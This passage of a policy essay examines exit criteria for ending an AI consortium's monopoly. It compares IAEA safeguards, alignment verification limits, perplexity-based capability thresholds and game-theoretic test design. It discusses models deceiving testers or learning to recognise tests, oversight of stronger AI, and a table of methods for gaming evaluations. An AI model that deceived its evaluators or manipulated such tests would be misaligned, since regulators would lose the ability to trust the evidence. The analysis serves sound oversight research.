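There is no fixed timetable for a first broader conclusion. Japan's protocol took effect in December 1999, and *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, a statement by Japan's mission in Vienna, notes that the IAEA has drawn the conclusion every year since 2004. The United Arab Emirates waited about twelve years. Lesotho and Morocco each waited about thirteen, and received their first conclusions for 2023 and 2024, respectively. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose protocol dates from 2003, still had no broader conclusion as of the 2023 statement. A state may wait because it is slow to supply information or lacks a capable nuclear authority, not necessarily because the IAEA suspects it.

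Once the IAEA is confident that a state has no hidden plant, it has less need for frequent routine inspections of declared fuel, because the state would have nowhere to turn that fuel into bomb material. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) also reports the finding as a mark of international confidence.

The broader conclusion has also served as a criterion for ending restrictions. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, some sanctions and restrictions were due to end after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for Iran. The IAEA never reached it, and Iran stopped applying its additional protocol in 2021, but UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme still expired in October 2023. European governments kept their own sanctions, and the UN restrictions returned in 2025. Under such terms, a party can end restrictions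 early by supplying proof, but one that cannot or will not do so only has to wait. An AI treaty that offered a date as an alternative to evidence would have the same weakness.

### When the IAEA cannot reach a conclusion

The IAEA can withhold a conclusion without accusing anyone. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) expresses regret that the IAEA again did not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, where conditions outside the country's control prevent inspectors from verifying some declared material. The IAEA found no sign of a proliferation concern in Ukraine and still drew the narrower conclusion.

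Iran is a much more serious case. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assesses that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for safety reasons after military attacks on Iran in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). By then Iran had accumulated more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. For 2025, the IAEA could not draw even the narrower conclusion about material at several facilities. In February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable" given the attacks and continuing threats (IAEA, 2026). CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that Iran had still not let inspectors into one enrichment plant.

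The IAEA has also withdrawn conclusions because its access was too weak. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, whose original 1974 text suspends most inspection rights. The IAEA's board called this text a weakness in 2005, but the agency kept drawing conclusions for states that used it until it changed its policy for 2024. The number of states using the text fell from 21 at the end of 2023 to 15 a year later and 11 by the end of 2025. Years of requests had achieved less, so losing the conclusion may have persuaded some governments to accept more inspection.

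### Objections to the system and the IAEA's replies

Outsiders can't check how the IAEA reaches its judgement on a particular state. It publishes its conclusions and some background but keeps most of the evidence confidential, partly because states would otherwise share less. The IAEA answers critics by pointing to its uniform procedures and independent evaluation. These should make its judgements more consistent, but a government that disagrees with a judgement still can't redo the analysis behind it.

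The sharpest dispute has been over the State-level concept, the practice of planning safeguards around a state as a whole. Inspectors previously followed a mostly standard schedule for each type of facility. Under the State-level concept, two states with similar reactors may receive different amounts of inspection because their other capabilities differ. The dispute intensified after the IAEA's director general issued a report, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Rockwood, a former head of safeguards in the IAEA's legal office, calls the reaction "decidedly vitriolic" in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. She points out that some states also used the occasion to question measures in place since the early 1990s.

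Russia worried that political bias or foreign intelligence could influence the IAEA's treatment of a state. Hibbs (2012), in *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards*, urged supporters of the new approach to resolve Russia's concerns so that the system could adapt. The IAEA replied in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that the approach created no new rights or obligations. The agency limited itself to six factors, such as a state's technical capabilities and its cooperation with inspectors. Naming the factors makes favouritism easier to spot, but someone must still judge how cooperative a state is.

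States also disagree about whether the IAEA should have wider access. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, quotes an objection that states without nuclear weapons should not have to accept more duties while the nuclear-weapon states neglect disarmament. A consortium that demanded inspections of other AI developers but refused to be inspected itself would invite the same complaint.

The most basic objection is that finding no sign of hidden activity doesn't prove there is none. The IAEA goes from "found no indication" to "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", and that step is only as reliable as its search. It claims to offer credible assurance, not certainty, that there is no hidden activity, and says it can't offer even that for a state without an Additional Protocol. It doesn't publish a probability, but if each of the 75 broader conclusions for 2025 independently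 had a 99% chance of being right, there would be a 53% chance that at least one was wrong.

Renewing the conclusion each year makes it more reliable, but not necessarily by much. If each evaluation had an independent 30% chance of finding a secret plant, the plant would go undetected through five evaluations only 17% of the time. But if inspectors missed it because they didn't know what to look for, as with Iraq's old-fashioned enrichment method, they might still miss it after five more years of the same inspections.

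### A yearly conclusion about alignment

Governments could copy the IAEA's practice of letting inspectors conclude only what their access supports. The table shows how this might work for a consortium.

| What inspectors can examine | Strongest conclusion they could draw |
|---|---|
| Only the consortium's reports | None |
| Models that the consortium declares | No sign of misalignment in the declared models |
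| All models, training records, staff and computing sites | No sign of misalignment in any of the consortium's systems |

Under this rule, the consortium could not earn a stronger conclusion by publishing better test results while keeping its training records closed. If an exit criterion required the strongest conclusion, the consortium would have a reason to open them. Inspectors should state whether they found a problem, lacked access or had not finished, since each calls for a different response from governments.

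A conclusion that lapses unless inspectors renew it also keeps the burden of proof on those who claim the systems are safe, as a safety case does. Once exclusive development ends, each developer could need its own conclusion, and a developer that lost it could be limited to less capable systems.

For AI, a year between findings is probably too long. The IAEA's report for 2025 reached its board in June 2026, when some of the evidence was more than a year old. Inspectors should also have to renew the conclusion before each increase in capability. Revoking the conclusion would not undo the harm from a model that someone had already copied, just as Iran's enriched uranium remained after the country lost its conclusion.

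### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors can account for nuclear material because a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two places at once. A model's weights are a computer file, so someone can copy them without changing the original, and no accounting equation would reveal the theft.

Nuclear inspectors also know what to look for, because physics determines which isotopes enrichment leaves behind, whoever runs the plant. Misalignment has no settled signature, and the signs that researchers find in one model may be absent from the next. Finding no signs of misalignment in a model therefore gives an inspector less reason for confidence than finding only natural uranium in a building.

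The IAEA can accumulate evidence about a state because the state usually keeps the same territory, facilities and officials from one year to the next. The decision to open AI development depends on a method, and each new generation of models may change how well that method works. Japan's 22 years of broader conclusions all concern the same state, while a consortium's 22 yearly conclusions might cover dozens of different systems, all weaker than the ones other developers would go on to build.

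Perhaps the largest difference is that Iraq's officials knew what they had hidden, so inspectors could question them, trace their purchases and hope that one would talk. The consortium's staff could declare everything honestly and still be wrong, because the flaw might be in a model that neither they nor the inspectors understood. More access would help inspectors catch a dishonest consortium, but it would help them find an honest mistake only if they had methods that the staff lacked.

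The IAEA's approach fits much better if the question is whether developers are following the rules after exclusive development ends. Inspectors would then be judging a developer that knew whether it was cheating and needed physical chips that they could count. The developer could declare its data centres and training runs, and inspectors could compare these declarations with chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. That could support a broader conclusion that the developer had no hidden training programme, but it would not show whether the permitted training produced aligned models.

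## Whether alignment can ever be declared solved

Inspectors can judge only the models that exist when they look. One argument against ever ending exclusive development starts from this limit:

1. Researchers can show that a method produces aligned systems only up to some level of capability, C.
2. Opening lets developers go beyond C.
3. Evidence from systems below C may not hold for systems above it.
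4. No finite amount of evidence can therefore settle the matter for good.

### Testing the premises

Experiments can only test AI systems that already exist. A good theory could let researchers predict how more capable systems would behave, just as engineers can calculate the load on a bridge longer than any yet built, but AI has no such theory yet.

Opening lets other developers go beyond C if governments lift every legal limit. If governments let them work only up to C, the consortium keeps its monopoly above C.

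The consortium's next model would also exceed C, so the argument supports a permanent cap on everyone better than it supports a permanent monopoly.

Evidence that one model is aligned may not carry over to a stronger one. Much depends on how likely that failure is, and there are good reasons to worry. A weak model that tries to deceive its testers will probably do it badly, but a stronger one may succeed, so a clean test result is weaker evidence for the stronger model. Models also gain new abilities unexpectedly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that further transformative capabilities are likely, but that he doesn't know what they will be and OpenAI may not be testing for them. According to the Free Press Journal, he also expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve.

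Some methods might still generalise. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a change to the training objective, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, outperforming the model that supervised it. This suggests that people might be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But the method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment, and GPT-4 had no evident reason to resist its training.

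### What a run of successes is worth

The earlier formula for a run of aligned generations extends to more than one future step. If a method has worked at all n steps in capability so far, and governments know nothing else about it, the chance that it works at the next m steps as well is:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After ten successes, the chance that the method keeps working is 92% for one more step, 52% for ten more and 10% for a hundred more. This chance approaches zero as the number of further steps, m, grows, so on these assumptions the method will eventually fail and the argument is right.

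The result changes if governments have some reason to think the method works at every level. Suppose they gave this a 20% chance before anyone tried the method, and otherwise knew nothing. Ten successes would raise the 20% to 73%, and the chance that the method keeps working would then be at least 73% for any number of further steps.

Governments that started out 20% confident that the method works would need 395 successes in a row to reach 99%. If they started at 90% because they had a well-tested explanation of why it works, they would need only ten. No finite record could make them certain in either case, but the same is true of every law of physics.

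### Whether aligned systems could align their successors

People might not have to align every generation of AI themselves, because an aligned system could train the next one, which could train the one after that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says no system can do this yet.

The hopeful view is that each generation of AI would be better than the last at finding flaws. A comment on the LessWrong post *on the adolescence of technology* argues that an AI robustly smarter than humans would recognise the danger of building AIs much smarter than itself, and would ban or pause full recursive self-improvement unless it could solve alignment immediately. That is plausible if the AI acts on its own judgement, but an aligned AI does what its developers intend, and a developer in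 a hurry might tell it to carry on.

A chain of successors also passes on mistakes. If each generation has a 99% chance of aligning the next, the chance that the whole chain is still aligned falls below one half after 69 generations. If the risk of failure instead starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Evidence for this route would therefore have to show that the risk falls with each generation, not just that it is low.

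Early results on AIs supervising stronger AIs are not reassuring. In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied games in which trusted models oversee a more capable one. They estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger model was 400 Elo points ahead, a gap at which the better chess player would take about 91% of the points. The rate was about 52% in debates but less than 14% in three other games.

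The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with how much it could speed up the training of more capable models.

### What impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers argue that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues published a proof about superintelligence, based on Alan Turing's 1936 work. The proof starts with a hypothetical checker that can tell, for any program and input, whether the program would ever harm people. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program causes this harm only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether P ever finishes. Turing proved that no program can do that for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

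Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. Alignment would be such a property if anybody could define it precisely. Engineers can still verify some individual programs. By 2009, they had proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires, having designed it with the proof in mind. A government could reject any AI system that its developer could not verify. This would wrongly exclude some safe systems, but it would not require a method that judges every system correctly.

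Rice's theorem also applies to programs regardless of their intelligence, and it assumes they have unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights and limited input length is finite, so in principle someone could test it on every input. In practice there are far too many to test, since a model with 100,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,000 tokens. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that even simple properties of a common type of neural network can take impractically long to check in the worst case, at least with any known method. This is a better reason than Rice's theorem for doubting that anyone can verify today's opaque models.

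Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) considered whether an agent that acts only when it can prove an action is safe could approve an aligned successor. Löb's theorem implies that such an agent cannot generally prove that its own method of proof is trustworthy. It therefore can't approve a successor that uses the same method, only one that uses weaker mathematics. Current models don't act on proofs, and an agent that accepted high probability instead of proof would not face this obstacle in the same form.

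Developers might be able to predict that an aligned system would avoid catastrophe without knowing how, just as a chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without knowing the moves. This is a reply to people who sometimes argue that nobody can predict a mind cleverer than their own. Developers would still need good evidence about what the system was trying to do, and getting that evidence is the hard part.

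These results rule out a test that works on every system, but they do not rule out an exit criterion. They are a reason to favour systems that developers have built to be checked.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Governments could also judge an alignment method good enough up to a stated level of capability, and require new evidence before anyone goes beyond it, without declaring alignment solved. This would require a way to measure capability. Training computation is a poor measure because better algorithms produce more capable systems with the same computation.

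On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text or code it has not seen. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is:

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. The table gives the scores OpenAI and Microsoft published and converts each into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

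| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token | Reported ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | Comparable score to the GPT-5.6 Sol base model |
| A later OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematics problems |
| Expected future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

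OpenAI says it saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge at scores below 0.8. Only ten percentage points of accuracy separate GPT-3.5 from the mathematics model, so a small change in the score can accompany a large change in what models do. Nobody could have predicted the scores at which these abilities would emerge, and Pachocki admits that it wasn't obvious when they would appear. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about the score at which the next danger will appear.

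Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes in full. Developers use different test and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

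The omission of later training is the most serious of these. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models improved enormously through reasoning and other later training. A perplexity limit could have missed much of that progress. He also doubts that the lower score caused the jump in mathematics, because many other things were improving at the same time.

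Comparisons between companies depend on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict equally well per character, but one uses tokens averaging four characters and the other five. If the first scores 0.80, the second scores 1.00, a difference as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and a model just below 0.8. Microsoft's score is comparable with OpenAI's because it used the same tokens and test data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies may have to report a score per byte instead.

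Because the lowest possible score is unknown, each step is hard to interpret. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the remaining error. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes only a twentieth. Steps of the same size may not increase danger by the same amount, so governments could not safely assume that evidence from one step applies to the next. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports that, according to Google DeepMind researchers, a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

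Perplexity could still be useful as one limit among several. Pachocki would combine it with other measurements. Within a single company that keeps the same data and tokens, it gives early warning that a new model is unlike anything tested before.

### The proposals of November 2026

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before exceeding it, and later on a framework of successive limits. His example of such an achievement is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He thinks this is urgent because AI-driven research could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

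On 30 November, OpenAI followed with a statement of two principles: there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grew, and as people became more capable. OpenAI would base the criteria for the first threshold on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

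Under OpenAI's principles, some limits would remain even after alignment was solved. The company argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If so, solving alignment would not be enough to justify ending the limits, which would also depend on how much power people want to leave to machines. OpenAI says society must decide how much.

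In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, turns this argument into principles for legislation. It calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a means of pacing the frontier. The last would allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains.

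The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Regulators could extend it, and Anthropic will first try a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). If each generation had to wait until the previous one's waiting period ended, there could be at most about four to six a year. That would leave more time for tests, but it would not limit how much each generation improved, and the wait could end even if no one had shown that the model was safe.

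Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He writes that choices can make the risks very small but never precisely zero, so he too proposes no point at which alignment would count as solved. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely. That objection matters for any standard based on successive limits, because each new permission assumes that safeguards can catch up.

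### The milestone and its judge

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. An exit criterion consists mostly of these details, though an essay can reasonably omit them.

A concrete milestone might require monitors to catch at least 95% of sabotage attempts by a model that is trying to hide them. To support this with 95% confidence, the monitors would have to catch all of 59 independent attempts in a test. But the attempts would be staged, and the result would apply only to models like the one tested, so every later limit would need a new test.

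Better monitoring would show that overseers can notice misbehaviour, but a well-monitored model may still be misaligned. That evidence could be enough for a company or consortium to continue its work while monitored. Before letting others develop frontier AI, governments would also need evidence that each new developer would run the monitors and stop when they raised an alarm.

OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require judgement, so it matters who interprets them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Mowshowitz also asks who would audit Amodei's risk assessments and who would decide whether they were good enough. A consortium judging its own milestone would have a similar conflict of interest.

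### Ending exclusivity or moving its boundary

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level are developed. Exclusivity concerns who may develop them. OpenAI and Amodei want rules for competing companies, and OpenAI explicitly opposes a race with only one winning company. Their limits would apply to every developer, so nobody could gather evidence from AIs above a limit until all developers were allowed past it.

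A consortium could use the same kind of limits differently. Suppose it has built systems up to level 5 and studied them for several years. Governments could then let other developers work up to level 3 while the consortium continued above that. This answers much of the no-finish-line argument, because the evidence would come from systems more capable than any that outsiders could legally build. Governments would not have to extrapolate from weak systems to strong ones to justify opening level 3, though they would still need evidence about how outsiders would behave.

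The consortium would keep its monopoly, but over a smaller and more distant range of systems. That might be enough for most purposes. If level 3 systems could cure diseases and run companies, few people would suffer from being unable to build level 6. But the boundary would have to be enforced for as long as systems above it were dangerous. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, it will fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. The consortium would also remain more powerful than anyone else, which some people consider the greater danger.

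If defenders stayed far enough ahead for the world to withstand a misaligned system, governments could end exclusive development completely, even though some developers would fail to align their systems. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Governments would have to show that defence keeps its advantage as both sides improve, and that claim also extends beyond any capability level yet tested.

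### Steps that governments cannot take back

Limits tied to capability work best if governments can lower them again after bad news. Governments can revoke a licence, close a data centre or switch off a model that runs on a company's own servers. None of these measures works once the weights or the training method have spread.

A model's weights could be stolen even if nobody publishes them. If twenty developers each had a 1% chance a year of losing a model's weights to thieves, the chance of at least one theft within five years would be 63%. Inspectors could still stop honest developers from using the model by revoking a yearly finding, but this would not stop the thieves.

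A copied model may also become more capable after its release. Step-by-step reasoning improved models without lowering their perplexity, and a similar discovery could improve weights that are already public. A model below the limit when released could then be dangerous a few years later. A developer who knows how to train a level 3 system may also be able to reach level 4 by using more chips. Evidence for opening a level should therefore cover at least one level above it, in case somebody cheats.

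Governments should demand stronger evidence for steps that are harder to undo. Moderately good evidence might justify letting outsiders train models in data centres that inspectors can shut down, because governments could still largely reverse that decision. Publishing a training method is much harder to reverse. Publishing weights is almost impossible to reverse, so it should come last and be limited to models much less capable than those the consortium has already searched for failures.

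## How exit criteria can be manipulated

Many of the people who supply and judge the evidence for opening frontier AI development have a stake in the decision. Some would benefit if governments ended the monopoly too early, and others if governments kept it too long. Either group could manipulate an exit criterion in its favour, often without saying anything false.

### Who gains from each error

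The consortium's staff and its leading member states would benefit from delaying the end of the monopoly, since the staff would lose secure jobs and a good deal of influence when it ended, and the states would lose control over the most powerful AI in the world. Excluded companies would benefit from ending it quickly, because each would keep the profits of an early start while everyone shared the risk. Excluded states would also benefit from a quick end if they distrust the consortium or expect to gain more from their own AI industry than from a share of the consortium's benefits.

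These interests can reverse. The consortium's best engineers might raise billions for their own companies as soon as the law allowed it. A leading state that makes most of the world's chips might expect to win the race that would follow the end of exclusive development. A company far behind its competitors might rather buy from a consortium than face a dominant rival. A small country might rather have a vote in a consortium than a neighbour with its own superintelligence.

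It is hard to infer a company's motives from its public positions, because a company that sincerely feared AI and one that wanted to shut out competitors could ask for the same rules. Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation has led people to accuse it of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes rules to benefit itself.

A treaty's wording can also create new interests. Suppose the limits on AI end only once there is a global project that includes a particular state. Finke points out that this state would have considerable influence over whether the limits continue, since it could keep them in force by staying out.

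### Methods open to both sides

Each of these methods works in either direction.

| Method | To open too early | To prolong the monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Pick tests that flawed methods usually pass | Pick tests that sound methods usually fail |
| Withholding results | Leave out failed runs | Call successful runs too dangerous to publish |
| Training to the test | Train the model on material that resembles the test | Submit a carelessly trained model as the method's best example |
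| Redefining terms | Count only deliberate deception as misalignment | Count every wrong answer as misalignment |
| Managing incidents | Hide them or blame the user | Stage them or exaggerate trivial ones |
| Selecting experts | Appoint people who want to build frontier AI | Appoint people who think no system can be safe |
| Changing the conditions | Drop one that is hard to meet | Add one after the consortium has met the rest |

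The consortium can manipulate exit criteria more easily than excluded companies can, because it controls the models and the data. If its leaders want to delay the exit, they can choose not to run the decisive experiment and blame the budget. Excluded companies can't run frontier tests, so they would mainly have to try to influence definitions, experts and politicians.

It can be hard to notice that a technical term has been redefined. For example, if a rule set a minimum perplexity for models, a company could meet it by switching to longer tokens, which raise the score without making the model less capable.

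### Winning approval without lying

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much a party can gain just by designing the test. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full result to a judge. The same calculation applies to tests for ending exclusive development.

Suppose everyone agrees there is a 30% chance that opening is safe, and the judge approves if the chance is at least 50%. With no further evidence, the judge refuses. A perfect test would lead to approval 30% of the time. But a party that wants approval can design a test that every safe method passes and that three in seven unsafe methods also pass.

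In 100 such cases, 30 methods would be safe, and all of them would pass. Of the 70 unsafe methods, 30 would also pass. Half of the 60 passes would come from safe methods, so the judge would put the chance that a passing method is safe at exactly 50%. The party would win approval 60% of the time, even though the judge knew how the test worked and nobody lied about the result.

In general, if the prior chance of safety is p and the judge's bar is b, the most that a supporter of opening can win is:

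p/b

At a 90% bar, this is 0.3/0.9, or 33%, which is barely more than a perfect test would give.

An opponent of opening can use the same trick. If p is already below the bar, the opponent only has to make sure that nobody learns anything. If p is above the bar, the opponent can design a test that every unsafe method fails, along with as many safe ones as possible while a failure still leads the judge to refuse. The chance of refusal is then almost:

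(1 − p)/(1 − b)

The table compares a supporter who starts from a 30% chance of safety with an opponent who starts from 95%. A perfect test would lead to approval 30% of the time in the supporter's case and refusal 5% of the time in the opponent's.

| Judge's bar | Approval when a supporter designs the test | Refusal when an opponent designs the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 38% | 25% |
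| 90% | 33% | 50% |

Raising the bar therefore protects governments from people who want to open development too early, but it also makes it easier for others to delay. At a 90% bar, an opponent could block half of all attempts to open it, even though only one in twenty was unsafe.

In the model, both sides start with the same estimate, the judge understands the test and has no other evidence, and the designer can build any test, including a perfect one. The designer also reports truthfully, though Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the designer can withhold some results, provided the judge knows which test was run and can verify whatever the designer reports. A real designer couldn't arrange for exactly three in seven unsafe methods to pass, since nobody would know which methods were unsafe. But it could make the test easier or leave out the situations that worried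 it most.

They also prove that no other way of communicating would get the designer approval more often. So 60% is the maximum in this example, but only if the judge understands what the designer is doing. A judge who didn't know how the test worked might approve every time.

Robertson extends the model to a judge who fears a wrong decision much more than a missed opportunity. The designer still gains, unless it underestimates how strongly the judge feels. A test aimed at a 50% bar would never persuade a judge whose bar was 90%. This is a reason to keep the bar secret from whoever designs the tests, but the judge could easily move a secret bar. It seems better to publish the bar and have somebody else design the tests.

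### Deciding when to stop testing

In practice, evidence arrives gradually, so an applicant can also choose when to stop collecting it. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant who pays for research bit by bit and publishes every result. The applicant applies as soon as the results would persuade the judge to approve, and gives up if they become so discouraging that more research isn't worth the expense.

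Honest evidence can't change the judge's average belief in advance, because good and bad news have to balance. If the applicant gives up when the chance of safety falls to s, its own chance of winning approval is therefore:

(p − s)/(b − s)

If research is free, the applicant never gives up while any hope remains, so s is zero and the chance is p/b, the same 60% as before. If the applicant gives up at 10%, the chance falls to 50%.

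Henry and Ottaviani then compare judges with different powers. A judge who can always ask for more evidence sets a higher bar, because the judge doesn't pay for the research. The applicant expects this and gives up sooner. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bar rises from 50% to 90% and the applicant now gives up at 20% instead of 10%. The chance of approval falls from 50% to 14%. Of the 30 safe methods in every 100, the applicant would abandon about 17, up from 5.

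A judge who commits to a standard of evidence in advance sets a lower one than a judge who decides along the way, because a reachable standard keeps the applicant working. Both the judge and the applicant are better off with the advance commitment. This is a good argument against adding conditions after the consortium has met the old ones, even for someone who mainly fears opening development too early, because researchers who expect the conditions to keep changing will produce less evidence.

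Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society may do best if the applicant controls the timing and the judge can only accept or refuse, but they count the applicant's profit as a benefit to society. Under this arrangement, the judge approves at the point where its expected gain is zero, which would be a bad deal for governments deciding about frontier AI.

An applicant for approval always wants to get it, but a consortium that wanted to keep its monopoly would have the opposite incentive, and could stop its research as soon as the results looked bad. Governments would then have to pay other researchers to continue the work.

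### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product built to pass a test. In September 2015, American regulators announced that the company had installed software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

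Repeating the official test could not have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by driving cars fitted with portable equipment on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator retested the cars and found they still polluted too much. The company confessed only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

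Two things worked here. Outsiders chose a test the company had not prepared for, and regulators withheld something the company badly wanted. Regulators would not have that leverage over a consortium that was happy to keep its monopoly.

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers deliberately programmed to detect emissions tests. A consortium acting in good faith could cause this by training its models on material resembling the exit tests. Inspectors should therefore check the training data for such material, even if they believe the staff are honest.

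### The tobacco industry's manufactured doubt

In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. A month later, they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to support research into smoking and health. They funded some respectable science, but much of it avoided the question of whether cigarettes caused cancer. One company, Brown & Williamson, described the strategy in a 1969 internal memo with the words "Doubt is our product." For decades, the companies' spokesmen insisted that nobody had proved the link and called for more research.

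Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies as an example of a party that can limit how much its studies reveal, but may find it difficult to suppress the results afterwards. Philip Morris did suppress results. In 1983, it made one of its scientists, Victor DeNoble, withdraw a paper suggesting that nicotine was addictive in rats, and the next year it closed his laboratory. In 2006, a US federal judge ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public for half a century about the dangers of smoking.

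Doubt tends to favour whatever the law already allows. Doubt about whether smoking was harmful kept cigarettes on sale, and doubt about whether AI systems are safe could keep an AI monopoly in place, because no study can remove every doubt on either question. Before a monopoly exists, doubt about the danger of AI would favour companies that want no restrictions.

The comparison with the tobacco industry is unfair to most people who worry about AI, because their doubts about alignment rest on much better evidence than the industry had. But a consortium could exploit sincere doubts as easily as manufactured ones by funding only the sceptics. Governments should ask who paid for a study and which questions its sponsor declined to fund.

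### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

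In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. The first is that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.

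The second reason is that the government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety. The third is that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

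Anthropic still makes a narrower commitment. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay further work until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Otherwise, it sets public goals that it calls ambitious but not binding, and reports on its progress.

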